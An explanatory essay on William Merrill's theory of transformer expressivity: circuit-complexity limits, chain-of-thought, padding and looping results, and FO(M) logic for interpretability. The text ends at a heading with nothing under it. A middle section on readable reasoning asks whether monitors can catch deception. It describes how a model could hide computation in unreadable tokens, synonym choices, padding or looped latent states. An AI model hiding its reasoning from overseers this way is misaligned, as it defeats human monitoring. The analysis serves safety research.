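# What William Merrill's theory of transformer expressivity implies for AI reasoning and interpretability

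## From transformers to circuits: the theorem behind Merrill's work

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind almost all large language models. The theory of transformer expressivity is about what such a network could compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Its best-known results are about problems that no setting of the weights can solve, so more data and longer training will not help with them.

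William Merrill, an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) and a part-time researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has made these limits a major focus of his research, according to TTIC's *Dr. William Merrill*. His main co-author is Ashish Sabharwal, also of Ai2. They compare the transformer with Boolean circuits, an older and better understood model of parallel computation.

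### The single pass

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and sends the vectors through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does two things. First comes attention, in which every position collects information from the others. For position i, an attention head computes

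aᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ) · hⱼ / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the vector at position j and s is a similarity score. The result is a weighted average of all the vectors, and similar vectors weigh more. A small feedforward network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer the model reads its answer off the final vector. One such run from input to answer is a single pass. (A model that writes out intermediate steps makes many passes, and other theorems apply to it.)

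A transformer computes all n positions in a layer at the same time, so the number of sequential steps depends only on the number of layers, however long the input is.

### Circuits, depth and three classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes one bit from the bits it receives, and the last gate gives the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey for logicians (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), gives the two standard measures of a circuit. Size is the number of gates, and depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work simultaneously, so depth corresponds to parallel running time.

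A single circuit takes inputs of only one length. An algorithm that handles every length therefore corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length n, and complexity theorists classify problems by how the circuits' size and depth must grow with n. The three classes that matter here all limit size to polynomial growth, such as n² or n³.

| Class | Depth | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
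| AC0 | constant | AND, OR, NOT | Does the input contain a 1? |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND, OR, NOT, at most two inputs each | What is the value of a long logical formula? |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. In AC0 and TC0, a gate may have any number of inputs. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because no AC0 circuit family computes majority. NC1 contains TC0 because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can compute majority. Most complexity theorists believe NC1 is also strictly larger than TC0, but this is unproven.

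Here "circuit" refers to a class of computation with which we compare the whole network, whereas in interpretability research it means a group of components inside a trained network that together carry out some task. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) note this difference in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* but suggest that threshold circuits (circuits with majority-type gates) would be a good formalism for describing mechanisms extracted from transformers.

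### The theorem and its proof

*The Parallelism Tradeoff*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, contains the result on which much of Merrill's later work builds. Take a transformer with d layers, and suppose that its internal values have at most c·log n bits for some constant c. This is the log-precision assumption. Then for every input length n there is a threshold circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function, and its depth is

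3 + (9 + 2k)·d

where k is the constant depth of a circuit that adds up n numbers. The input length n does not occur in the formula. In a single pass, then, a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC0.

The proof builds the circuit piece by piece, starting with a lookup table. A function that receives only c·log n bits has nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can store every answer. One AND gate recognises each possible input, and for each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit is 1. With the NOT gates, this makes three levels. The similarity score compares two vectors, so its table needs n²ᶜ rows, which is still polynomial. If n is 1,024 and each vector has 10 bits, the table has about a million rows. This step works for any function with inputs this short, so the theorem covers any choice of weights and any activation function computable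 within the same precision.

A lookup table isn't enough for attention, which sums over n terms, because a table covering n numbers at once would have exponentially many rows. Threshold circuits can use majority gates to add n numbers of logarithmic length in constant depth, including the rounding that computers apply to such sums. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that averaging is what takes transformers beyond AC0. If each attention head could attend to only one position, AND, OR and NOT gates would be enough.

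The last step is to count the circuit's depth. Computing the scores takes three levels, and adding them up to get Zᵢ takes k. Dividing each score by Zᵢ and multiplying by the vector takes another three, the weighted sum another k, and the feedforward network a final three, so each transformer layer takes 9 + 2k levels. The circuit handles all positions in parallel, which makes it wider but not deeper. Turning tokens into vectors adds three levels to the total. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is fixed too.

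The last technical condition is uniformity. A family with an unrelated circuit for every n could have the answers to undecidable problems built in, one per length, and no computer could realise it. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore prove that a machine with only O(log n) memory can print the circuit for each n, because it has to keep track of little more than the current layer and position. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), they prove a stricter form of uniformity, in which questions about the wiring take only logarithmic time to answer. The difference matters for one of the limits below.

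### The parallelism tradeoff

TC0 contains the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time. The transformer owes much of its success to parallel hardware. In training it processes all positions of a text at once, whereas older recurrent networks had to go token by token, and this makes training on very large collections of text affordable. The same parallelism makes the computation shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and suspect that any architecture that parallelises as well as the transformer has similar limits.

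They present this general version as speculation, and it is less well supported than the theorem. It is a plausible explanation of why the proof works, and an architecture that trains as fast and expresses more would refute it. They also say the restriction might make learning easier by narrowing the set of candidate functions, but that they have no evidence for this.

TC0 is still a broad class, which includes sorting and multiplying long numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer that evaluates any TC0 circuit written out in its input, so a fixed network can carry out any such computation if it receives the right instructions. Under standard conjectures, the problems outside TC0 include deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable and checking whether an arbitrary context-free grammar (the kind that describes the syntax of programming languages) generates a given string.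 These results concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may well succeed on short ones.

### Five objects in a row

The limit is especially clear when a model must track the order of five objects in a row. The model receives a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges the objects, and must give the final order. Anyone can do this with pencil and paper, one instruction at a time. The task is pure state tracking, which means following how a sequence of updates changes a state.

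The problem lies in NC1. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one, so a circuit can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, halving the list each round until one instruction remains. A list of 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds. Each round adds a small constant depth, and the number of rounds grows with log n, so the circuit's total depth also grows with log n.

It is also complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class reduces to it. David Barrington proved this in the 1980s with a construction that turns any NC1 circuit into a list of rearrangements. A list represents a bit by leaving the row unchanged if the bit is 0 and moving all five objects around in a cycle if it is 1. Appending the reverse cycle negates the bit. To compute the AND of two bits with lists A and B, one performs A, then B, then A backwards, then B backwards. If either list does nothing, the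 other cancels itself out and the order stays the same. With five objects, one can choose the two cycles so that, if both lists move the objects, the combination is again a cycle of all five, which can serve as input for the next gate.

Each level of gates makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of roughly n² instructions, which is still polynomial. The trick fails with four objects because the combinations always cancel when nested deeply enough. Constant-depth threshold circuits can keep track of four objects.

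If TC0 circuits could track five objects for every n, they could also evaluate every NC1 circuit, and the two classes would be the same. So if we assume that the classes differ and that transformers have log precision, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-object problem for all n in a single pass.

### Does the result depend on log precision?

Real models calculate with 16 or 32 bits, however long the text. Li and Cotterell (2025) therefore argue in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that idealisations whose precision grows with the input tend to overestimate what transformers can do. They analyse models with fixed precision, in which each position sees only earlier ones and, in the basic version, has no information about its own place in the text. Such a model is exactly as expressive as a small temporal logic whose only temporal operator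 means "at some earlier point". Equivalently, it can simulate exactly those automata that never return to a state they have left. It therefore cannot track even two objects that repeatedly swap places, since a second swap restores the original order.

The reason is rounding. If attention spreads over too many positions, each weight falls below the smallest number the model can represent and rounds to zero, so a head can use only a bounded number of positions. Position information helps, but London and Kanade show in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that constant-precision transformers are still strictly less expressive than AC0 circuits, even when the vectors grow longer with the input. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether a number of swaps is odd or even, so we know without relying on any conjecture that constant-precision transformers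 cannot solve the five-object problem.

Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows polynomially with the input length. Merrill's most recent work on the question, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), studies transformers that receive extra tokens without content. Their expressive power is exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with any precision from logarithmic to polynomial. Early theorists needed assumptions such as infinite precision and arbitrarily powerful feedforward networks to arrive at transformers that can compute everything a computer can.

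A limit on the more powerful idealisation also applies to the less powerful one, so Merrill's limits still hold if the objection is right, and they become stricter. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that fixed precision is closer to practice. They choose log precision because log n bits are enough for a position to encode its own place and point to a few others, but too few to pack the whole input into one value. The bit counts support their choice, since pointing to any of the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read takes 11 bits, and pointing to any of a million tokens takes 20, which a 32-bit number can hold.

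Training experiments also provide some evidence. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers to compute majority, and the models succeeded even on inputs longer than those in training. A theory that limits transformers to AC0 would have predicted failure. Log precision looks like the better description for the lengths at which people use these models.

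### Are the classes really different?

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open in early December 2026. Altabaa and colleagues treated the separation as a conjecture in October. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the AI-generated results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, lists no separation of the two classes. Anthropic has since published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

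A surprisingly small improvement on known lower bounds would prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. According to the problem description *TC0 wires*, last checked in August 2026, a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n to the power 1 + 1/cᵈ wires to decide whether the number of 1s in an n-bit input is odd, with c about 2.41. A bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would be enough to separate the classes. But if certain cryptographic functions are secure, a known barrier rules out a large family of techniques for proving stronger lower bounds against TC0.

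No one knows how long the question will stay open. On P versus NP, Fortnow sees "no good approaches" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026), while Aaronson expects a proof before long (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Merrill and Sabharwal once proposed a more modest test, training transformers on problems thought to separate TC0 from NC1. If a model generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

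In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes two related hardness conjectures, the exponential time hypothesis and its strong version, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, needs time 2 to the power c·n for some constant c > 0, and the new algorithm is slightly faster than that. Merrill's limits do not depend on either conjecture. They require that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot do everything that NC1 circuits or polynomial-time algorithms can do, and the new algorithm, which still takes far more than polynomial time, has no bearing on that. But the refutation does show that wide agreement among experts is weaker evidence for a hardness conjecture than it seemed a year ago.

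These limits rest on different assumptions. The limit on the five-object problem needs the strongest one, TC0 ≠ NC1. The limit on checking strings against an arbitrary context-free grammar needs only that TC0 differs from P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which could be true even if TC0 and NC1 are equal. The limit on computing the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, needs no conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0 under the strict form of uniformity, and the tightened version of Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem places log-precision transformers inside that same class.

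## What the proofs say about written steps, padding and depth

The limits on a single pass do not apply to a model that writes intermediate steps. Such a model reads the n input tokens, writes a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so each pass can build on the previous one. The tokens it writes before the answer are its chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out what a transformer gains from t(n) written steps, where t(n) may grow with the input length.

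They compare the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard model of step-by-step computation. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a few tapes. At each step it reads the symbols under its heads, writes new ones, moves each head by one cell and changes state. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some log-precision transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove one lower bound and two upper bounds:

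TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

TIME(t) contains the problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) contains those it can solve with about s tape cells. The first line implies that a transformer can simulate t steps of any Turing machine with t written steps.

### Simulating a tape without a tape

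A transformer can add tokens to its text but cannot overwrite them, so it cannot store a Turing machine's tape directly. In the proof, each written token records only what changed in one step: the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions its tape heads moved. To carry out the next step, the transformer has to determine which symbol is now under each tape head. One attention head averages all past moves, which gives the current position on the tape divided by the number of tokens so far. Another attention head finds the last token written when the machine was at that cell and retrieves the symbol. A feedforward network then applies the machine's rules.

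Cell 5 appears as 5/100 at one token and as 5/200 at another, and attention has to match the two. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash, which turns a pair (x, y) into the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and scales that vector to length 1. Scaling removes the common denominator, so (5/100, 1/100) and (5/200, 1/200) both give the same vector as (5, 1). The inner product of two such vectors is 1 only if they encode the same number.

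Here the proof needs a condition on layer normalisation, which rescales a position's vector before each part of a layer processes it. A standard transformer normalises the whole vector at once, but the construction needs projected pre-norm, in which each part of the layer can apply a linear map before normalising, and so pick out a few coordinates. Merrill and Sabharwal call this a slight generalisation of the standard design. They also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and that masking stops a position from attending to itself. The upper bounds hold with or without the conditions on normalisation and masking.

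The upper bounds have short proofs. A run takes n + t passes, and in each pass the newest position attends to at most n + t others, which gives the quadratic time bound. For the memory bound, a machine can simulate one pass with O(log n) memory because the pass lies in TC0. It can recompute each pass from scratch, so it needs to store only the t tokens written so far.

### How many steps are enough?

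Logarithmically many steps add little to what a transformer can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal first showed that a transformer with O(log n) steps can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. This left open whether it could solve the hardest problems in L, which probably lie outside TC0. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) answer this with a stronger bound, which they credit to earlier work by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues. They show that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, because it has few possible chains of tokens to write. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and for any fixed vocabulary the number of chains of length c·log n is polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit can therefore check all of them in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what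 the model would have written.

Linearly many steps are enough for every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton reads the input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The five-object problem is of this kind, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. The transformer writes the automaton's state after each of the n input symbols and then one more token with the verdict, so n + 1 steps suffice. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the number of steps for this problem must grow faster than log n, which still leaves a wide gap between the two bounds. Kolaitis and Sengupta point to separate work that computes minimum chain lengths for various algorithmic problems.

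With polynomially many steps, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. The lower bound covers every polynomial-time Turing machine, and the upper bound matches it because the square of a polynomial running time is still polynomial. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. P includes the previous section's problem of checking strings against an arbitrary context-free grammar. Merrill and Sabharwal add that polynomially many passes through a large model would probably take too much compute in practice.

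A Turing machine is also a poor guide to how long a chain of thought has to be, because it must move its head cell by cell to reach a stored value. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on a computer with random access to its memory, but simulating those steps on a Turing machine can take n² log n. For 1,000 items, that is roughly 10,000 steps against 10 million. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, including Merrill, 2026) shows how to remove most of this overhead. Its transformers run a textbook algorithm of t steps in about t·log² t written steps, or t·log t if the algorithm does not multiply or divide. But each construction uses a modified transformer, with vectors that slowly get longer as the input grows, an added recurrent layer, or vectors passed from step to step along with the tokens. It is not known whether an ordinary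 transformer of fixed width can do the same.

### Padding adds width and looping adds depth

Written steps are slow because the model has to generate them one at a time. Merrill has also studied two ways to add computation that keep more of the work parallel. One is to add padding tokens, which have no content but give the model more positions to compute at. The other is to loop the transformer, applying the same block of layers repeatedly, so that its depth can grow with the input while its number of weights stays the same.

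Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that a transformer with polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. Without padding, TC0 was only an upper bound. Attention over n positions makes about n² comparisons per layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. The proof uses the fact that every problem in uniform TC0 can be written as a logical formula with majority quantifiers. If the formula has k variables that each range over n positions, the model gets one padding token for each of the nᵏ combinations of values. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula at all those tokens at once. Three variables and 1,000 input tokens require a billion padding tokens, so the theorem shows what padding can achieve in principle.

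A fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 with any polynomial amount of padding, but looping a block of its layers probably takes it beyond TC0. If the block repeats on the order of (log n)ᵈ times, with d at least 1, the padded model solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class solvable by threshold circuits with depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. Together, the classes for all d make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very fast with a polynomial number of processors. These proofs again assume idealised attention and a modified normalisation step, but Svete and colleagues have since obtained the same classes with ordinary softmax attention, for models that a simple machine constructs separately for each input length.

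In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal show that looping log₂ n times is enough to recognize every regular language and to solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Following a long chain of implications is a problem of this type. The model first records which points are directly connected. In each round it then checks, for every pair of points i and j, whether it has already found paths from i to some third point k and from k to j, so the maximum path length it can detect doubles each round. With 128 points this takes only 32 layers, but it also needs one padding token for every triple of points, or about 2.1 million.

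The five-object problem needs no padding. For 1,024 rearrangements, a chain of thought works out the order of the objects after each one in turn. A looped transformer can instead combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as the NC1 circuit does, and finish in 10 rounds.

| Method | What grows with n | Cost for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | n + 1 written steps | 1,025 steps, one after another |
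| Looped transformer | log₂ n repeats of an 8-layer block, then 9 more layers | 10 repeats, 89 layers in total |
| Ordinary transformer, built for inputs up to this length | 4·log₂ n + 5 layers | 45 layers |

The last row also shows how many rearrangements a model of fixed depth can handle. By that formula, with log₂ n rounded up, 32 layers are enough for 64 rearrangements and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, which are the values without rounding.

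*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) generalises this contrast. Latent thought here means computation that a model carries from one iteration to the next in its internal vectors. This includes looped transformers and models that feed their last vector back in where a written token would go. Any computation is a network of operations, some of which depend on the results of others. In the paper's constructions, chain of thought takes a number of steps proportional to the total number of operations, while latent thought takes a number proportional to the longest sequence in which each operation depends on the one before. For example, merging 1,024 rearrangements in pairs takes 1,023 operations, but the longest sequence of dependent operations is 10.

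For any k ≥ 1, Xu and Sato prove that latent thought with (log n)ᵏ iterations solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ, whereas chain of thought with that many steps can solve only problems in the class one level below. The vectors in their latent models may grow polynomially with the input. Chain of thought has an advantage in estimating how many solutions a problem has and in sampling from some distributions, because it chooses tokens randomly and the latent models in the comparison are deterministic.

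Merrill and Sabharwal conclude from their theorems that padding and looping are promising parallel alternatives to chain of thought, though less powerful. Even with (log n)ᵈ repeats for some large d, a looped transformer cannot solve the hardest problems in P unless NC equals P, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### From required steps to readable reasoning

These papers treat written steps as a resource, like time or memory, and do not discuss whether people can learn anything by reading them. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models will have trouble hiding their reasoning if they have to write out intermediate results to solve hard problems, and cites the chain-of-thought theorems among its evidence. It argues that overseers would then have a "decisive strategic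 advantage" in monitoring models for deception.

The first part of this argument is sound for a standard transformer. The model keeps the internal vectors of earlier passes in memory, and later passes can read them, but a long computation cannot run unseen through those vectors. Each layer reads only vectors from the layer below, so a computation that moves through the stored vectors climbs one layer at a time and reaches the top after as many steps as the model has layers. Only a written token can carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. So if a task lies outside TC0, a transformer that solves it exactly at every length must pass serial work through its tokens, and through more than O(log n) of them. This result does not depend on the special normalisation, because it follows from the upper bounds alone.

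*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from exact solutions to average accuracy, and from possible models to any given trained model. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on it. A model cannot exceed this ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced with filler or other text that does not depend on the chain's contents. If the model does exceed the ceiling with its own chain, no constant-depth computation could have written that chain, even approximately. So on a task with a low ceiling, a successful model's chain of thought cannot be just a story made up after a single pass has found the answer.

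The five-object problem has 60 possible answers when restricted to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps. Assuming a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1, the ceiling on accuracy approaches 1 in 60 as the input grows. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write out each intermediate order solved every length tested, up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the intermediate orders, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

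Such a drop does not by itself show that a task needs serial steps. The same models fell to chance on variants that a constant-depth circuit can solve, because they had learned to rely on their written steps. The same caution applies to the paper's mathematics benchmarks, whose ceiling is unknown. Erasing the chain there lowered open-weight models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points.

### What the argument leaves out

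Even when the serial work has to pass through the text, the text need not be readable. In the proof for regular languages, the model writes one symbol for each state of the automaton. For the five objects, any 120 distinct tokens would do, even unrelated English words. A model could also write a fluent argument in which only the choice between synonyms carries the computation. Merrill and colleagues state that their theorems do not require the chain to be faithful or readable by humans. They do show that a single pass can recover the answer from the finished chain about as reliably as the model itself does. Checking the steps is harder, because a single-pass monitor can do it only if each step follows from the input and a few earlier steps by a shallow computation. If the model skips a stretch of serial work, the monitor would have to redo it.

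The argument also does not apply to tasks within TC0. The LessWrong post mistakenly gives XOR as an example of something a single pass cannot compute. A small feedforward network can compute the XOR of two bits, and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the XOR of n bits. TC0 is much larger than the post suggests, and the theorems do not show that planning a deception falls outside it. The padding theorem makes an overseer's job harder, because harmless text, like padding, gives a model extra positions that it could in principle use for parallel computation unrelated to the text's content.

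A transformer may still be able to solve a task outside TC0 in a single pass at the input lengths that matter in practice. In theory, an ordinary transformer with 80 layers could follow a quarter of a million rearrangements without writing anything down. So for state tracking, the theory gives overseers of deep models much less assurance that the model must write out its steps than "outside TC0" suggests. The assurance is stronger for the hardest problems in P, because if NC and P differ, even depth that grows like a power of log n is not enough to solve them.

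These results apply to standard transformers. In a looped transformer, a result can return to the start of the block without being written as a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs models that use L loops to perform L consecutive steps of a serial computation per token. With 16 loops per token, a computation of 1,024 steps produces a text of 64 tokens that shows every sixteenth state, so a reader cannot tell from the text's length how much serial work the model did. The construction assumes that the model's memory already holds the input in a suitable form, and the count excludes the computation needed to put it there.

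The theorems of He and colleagues also apply to latent reasoning, but in a form of little use to a human reader. A constant number of latent steps cannot exceed the ceiling either, so the serial work must still appear in a sequence of states that grows with the input. Those states are vectors, and each can hold far more information than a token. A comment quoted in the LessWrong post had already raised the possibility that developers might later replace chain of thought with less transparent recurrence. Efficiency is one reason to do so, since passing vectors between steps is among the changes that let Li and colleagues run textbook algorithms with little overhead. Training may be an obstacle. Zhou and Lu conjecture, but have not tested, that models with many loops per token are hard to train by next-token prediction, which gives no direct feedback on the steps between written tokens.

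## Logic as a language for interpreting transformers

If a model's text need not show how the model reached its answer, overseers have to look inside the network, where they find arithmetic on long vectors. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this arithmetic has an equivalent in a fairly simple logic, FO(M). Their theorem covers log-precision transformers that answer yes or no after a single pass. For each one, a single FO(M) sentence is true of exactly the texts the transformer accepts, whatever their length.

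FO(M) is first-order logic with an added majority quantifier. Its variables stand for positions in the text, and the formula a(i) means that the token at position i is an a. Formulas can also include comparisons between positions, sums of positions and the binary digits of a position. The standard quantifiers are ∃i ("for some position i") and ∀i ("for every position i"), and the majority quantifier Mi means "for at least half of the positions i".

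The proof uses circuit complexity. Log-precision transformers can solve only problems in the strictly uniform version of TC0, and Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that FO(M) defines exactly those problems. The theorem does not show the converse, that transformers can compute every FO(M) sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences describe problems an ordinary transformer cannot solve in a single pass, although transformers with padding tokens can solve exactly the problems FO(M) defines.

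### Attention as counting

Suppose an attention head gives every position the same score, and each a contributes 1 to the average while every other token contributes 0. The average is then the share of a's in the text. If a feedforward network checks whether this share is at least one half, the model has evaluated Mi. a(i). Checking whether the share is above zero gives ∃i. a(i). FO(M) can also express "for exactly k positions" using majority quantifiers. If a head attends only to positions with a certain property, its average corresponds to a majority vote among those positions, which FO(M) can express too.

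Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a head can attend evenly to about 67 million tokens with ordinary 16-bit numbers, but to only about 2,000 with 8-bit numbers, before its attention weights round to zero. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) gave an earlier translation into logic that assumed fixed precision. The resulting logic is too weak to express the next example, which transformers can learn in practice.

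The task is to recognise strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If a and b are the only tokens, this FO(M) sentence does it:

Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

At least half of the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. The first two conditions can both be true only if there are equal numbers of a's and b's.

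| Condition | aabb | aaabb | abab |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half are a | true (2 of 4) | true (3 of 5) | true (2 of 4) |
| At least half are b | true (2 of 4) | false (2 of 5) | true (2 of 4) |
| No b before an a | true | true | false |
| Whole sentence | true | false | false |

### Is an equivalent sentence an explanation?

The table also shows why each string is rejected. The string aaabb has too few b's, and abab has its letters in the wrong order. Merrill and Sabharwal compare an FO(M) sentence to a decision tree in this respect. Each part of the sentence is a constraint on the input, whereas the modules of a transformer map between "arbitrary latent spaces". They therefore "speculate" that translating models into FO(M) could make the models easier to interpret. They leave open how to translate them and whether people could use the result.

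Merrill and Sabharwal are more confident about FO(M) as a target language. Researchers had already designed a programming language called RASP to describe what transformers compute, but they had not proved that every transformer has a RASP program. Such a proof exists for FO(M), so Merrill and Sabharwal think extracting programs from transformers in FO(M), or in an equivalent language that is easier to use, is justified.

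But the theorem guarantees only that a sentence exists. The proof builds a circuit that carries out the model's arithmetic block by block, and a sentence obtained from that circuit would describe the same additions and multiplications in logical notation. A corollary in the same paper gives another equivalent description. Integer division is among the hardest problems in the strictly uniform version of TC0, so for any log-precision transformer and any input, there are two whole numbers, definable from the input in first-order logic, such that the model's answer is one particular bit of their quotient. For a spam filter, this division would give the same answer as the model without explaining why it blocked a message.

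The sentence may also be very long. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that it never needs quantifiers nested more than two deep, but this would not limit its length. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) compare transformers whose heads each attend to a single position with formulas in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "since" and "until". For some problems, the shortest formula is exponentially larger than the transformer. They also prove that checking whether two such transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so it takes exponential memory in the worst case. These results concern specially constructed families of problems, and FO(M) is a different logic, so trained models may be easier to describe. Still, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not rule out the same exponential increase in length.

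The theorem also doesn't connect parts of the sentence to parts of the network, such as the neurons and features that interpretability researchers study. The sentence specifies only which inputs the model accepts. One model might recognise aabb by comparing two counts, and another by pairing the first a with the last b and the second a with the second-to-last b. The same FO(M) sentence would be equivalent to both models, but at most one of them would work the way the sentence suggests.

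### Logics and programs closer to the network

The temporal logic that Li and Cotterell matched to fixed-precision transformers is more closely connected to the network's internals. When they construct a transformer from a formula, they give each part of the formula its own coordinate in the model's vectors, which is 1 wherever that part is true. They also tested trained language models. For two formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) that the logic can express, a linear classifier could identify the corresponding automaton's state from the model's vectors. For a language outside the logic, the states overlapped, and the model never learned to predict valid next tokens perfectly. The classifier's success is evidence that the vectors contain the states, but it cannot show that the model uses them.

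RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, looks more like code. Its variables are either sequences, with one value per position, or selectors, which correspond to attention patterns (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). Yang and Chiang defined a counting variant, C-RASP, in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). A C-RASP program can count the positions so far where a condition holds, add counts and compare them. To recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, it can count the a's, the b's, and the a's that come after a b. It accepts if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero. For aaabb the counts are 3, 2 and 0, so it rejects the string.

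This program nests one count inside another, because checking "has a b before it" also requires counting. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that programs with counts nested k deep are equivalent to transformers with k layers, provided that the model rounds its numbers everywhere except in the sums inside attention. The depth of nesting therefore gives the number of layers a model needs. In their experiments, models had to recognise strings with a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The theory predicts that one layer is enough for three blocks but not for four, and one-layer models scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four. Two-layer models scored 100% on four blocks. The predictions fit less well on the hardest task, twelve blocks, where ten layers should have been enough but ten-layer models reached only 62%.

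Turning a program into a transformer is easier than recovering a program from a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into weights, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), which Merrill co-wrote, collects recipes for encoding algorithms in weights by hand, from arithmetic in feedforward layers to moving data with attention. Such models are useful for testing interpretability methods because their algorithms are known in advance. But Tracr's models contain only the parts their programs need, and their attention is all-or-nothing, unlike that of ordinary trained models.

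Two other approaches avoid decoding the weights of an ordinary transformer. Friedman and colleagues trained transformers under constraints that make them convertible into readable programs, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) recounts. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) treats C-RASP as an "interpretable surrogate model" for transformers and presents the first automatic methods for checking C-RASP programs and for generating them from examples of accepted and rejected strings. But a program can match a model's answers on examples without working the way the model does, and the FO(M) theorem has the same limitation.

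### Recovering programs from trained transformers

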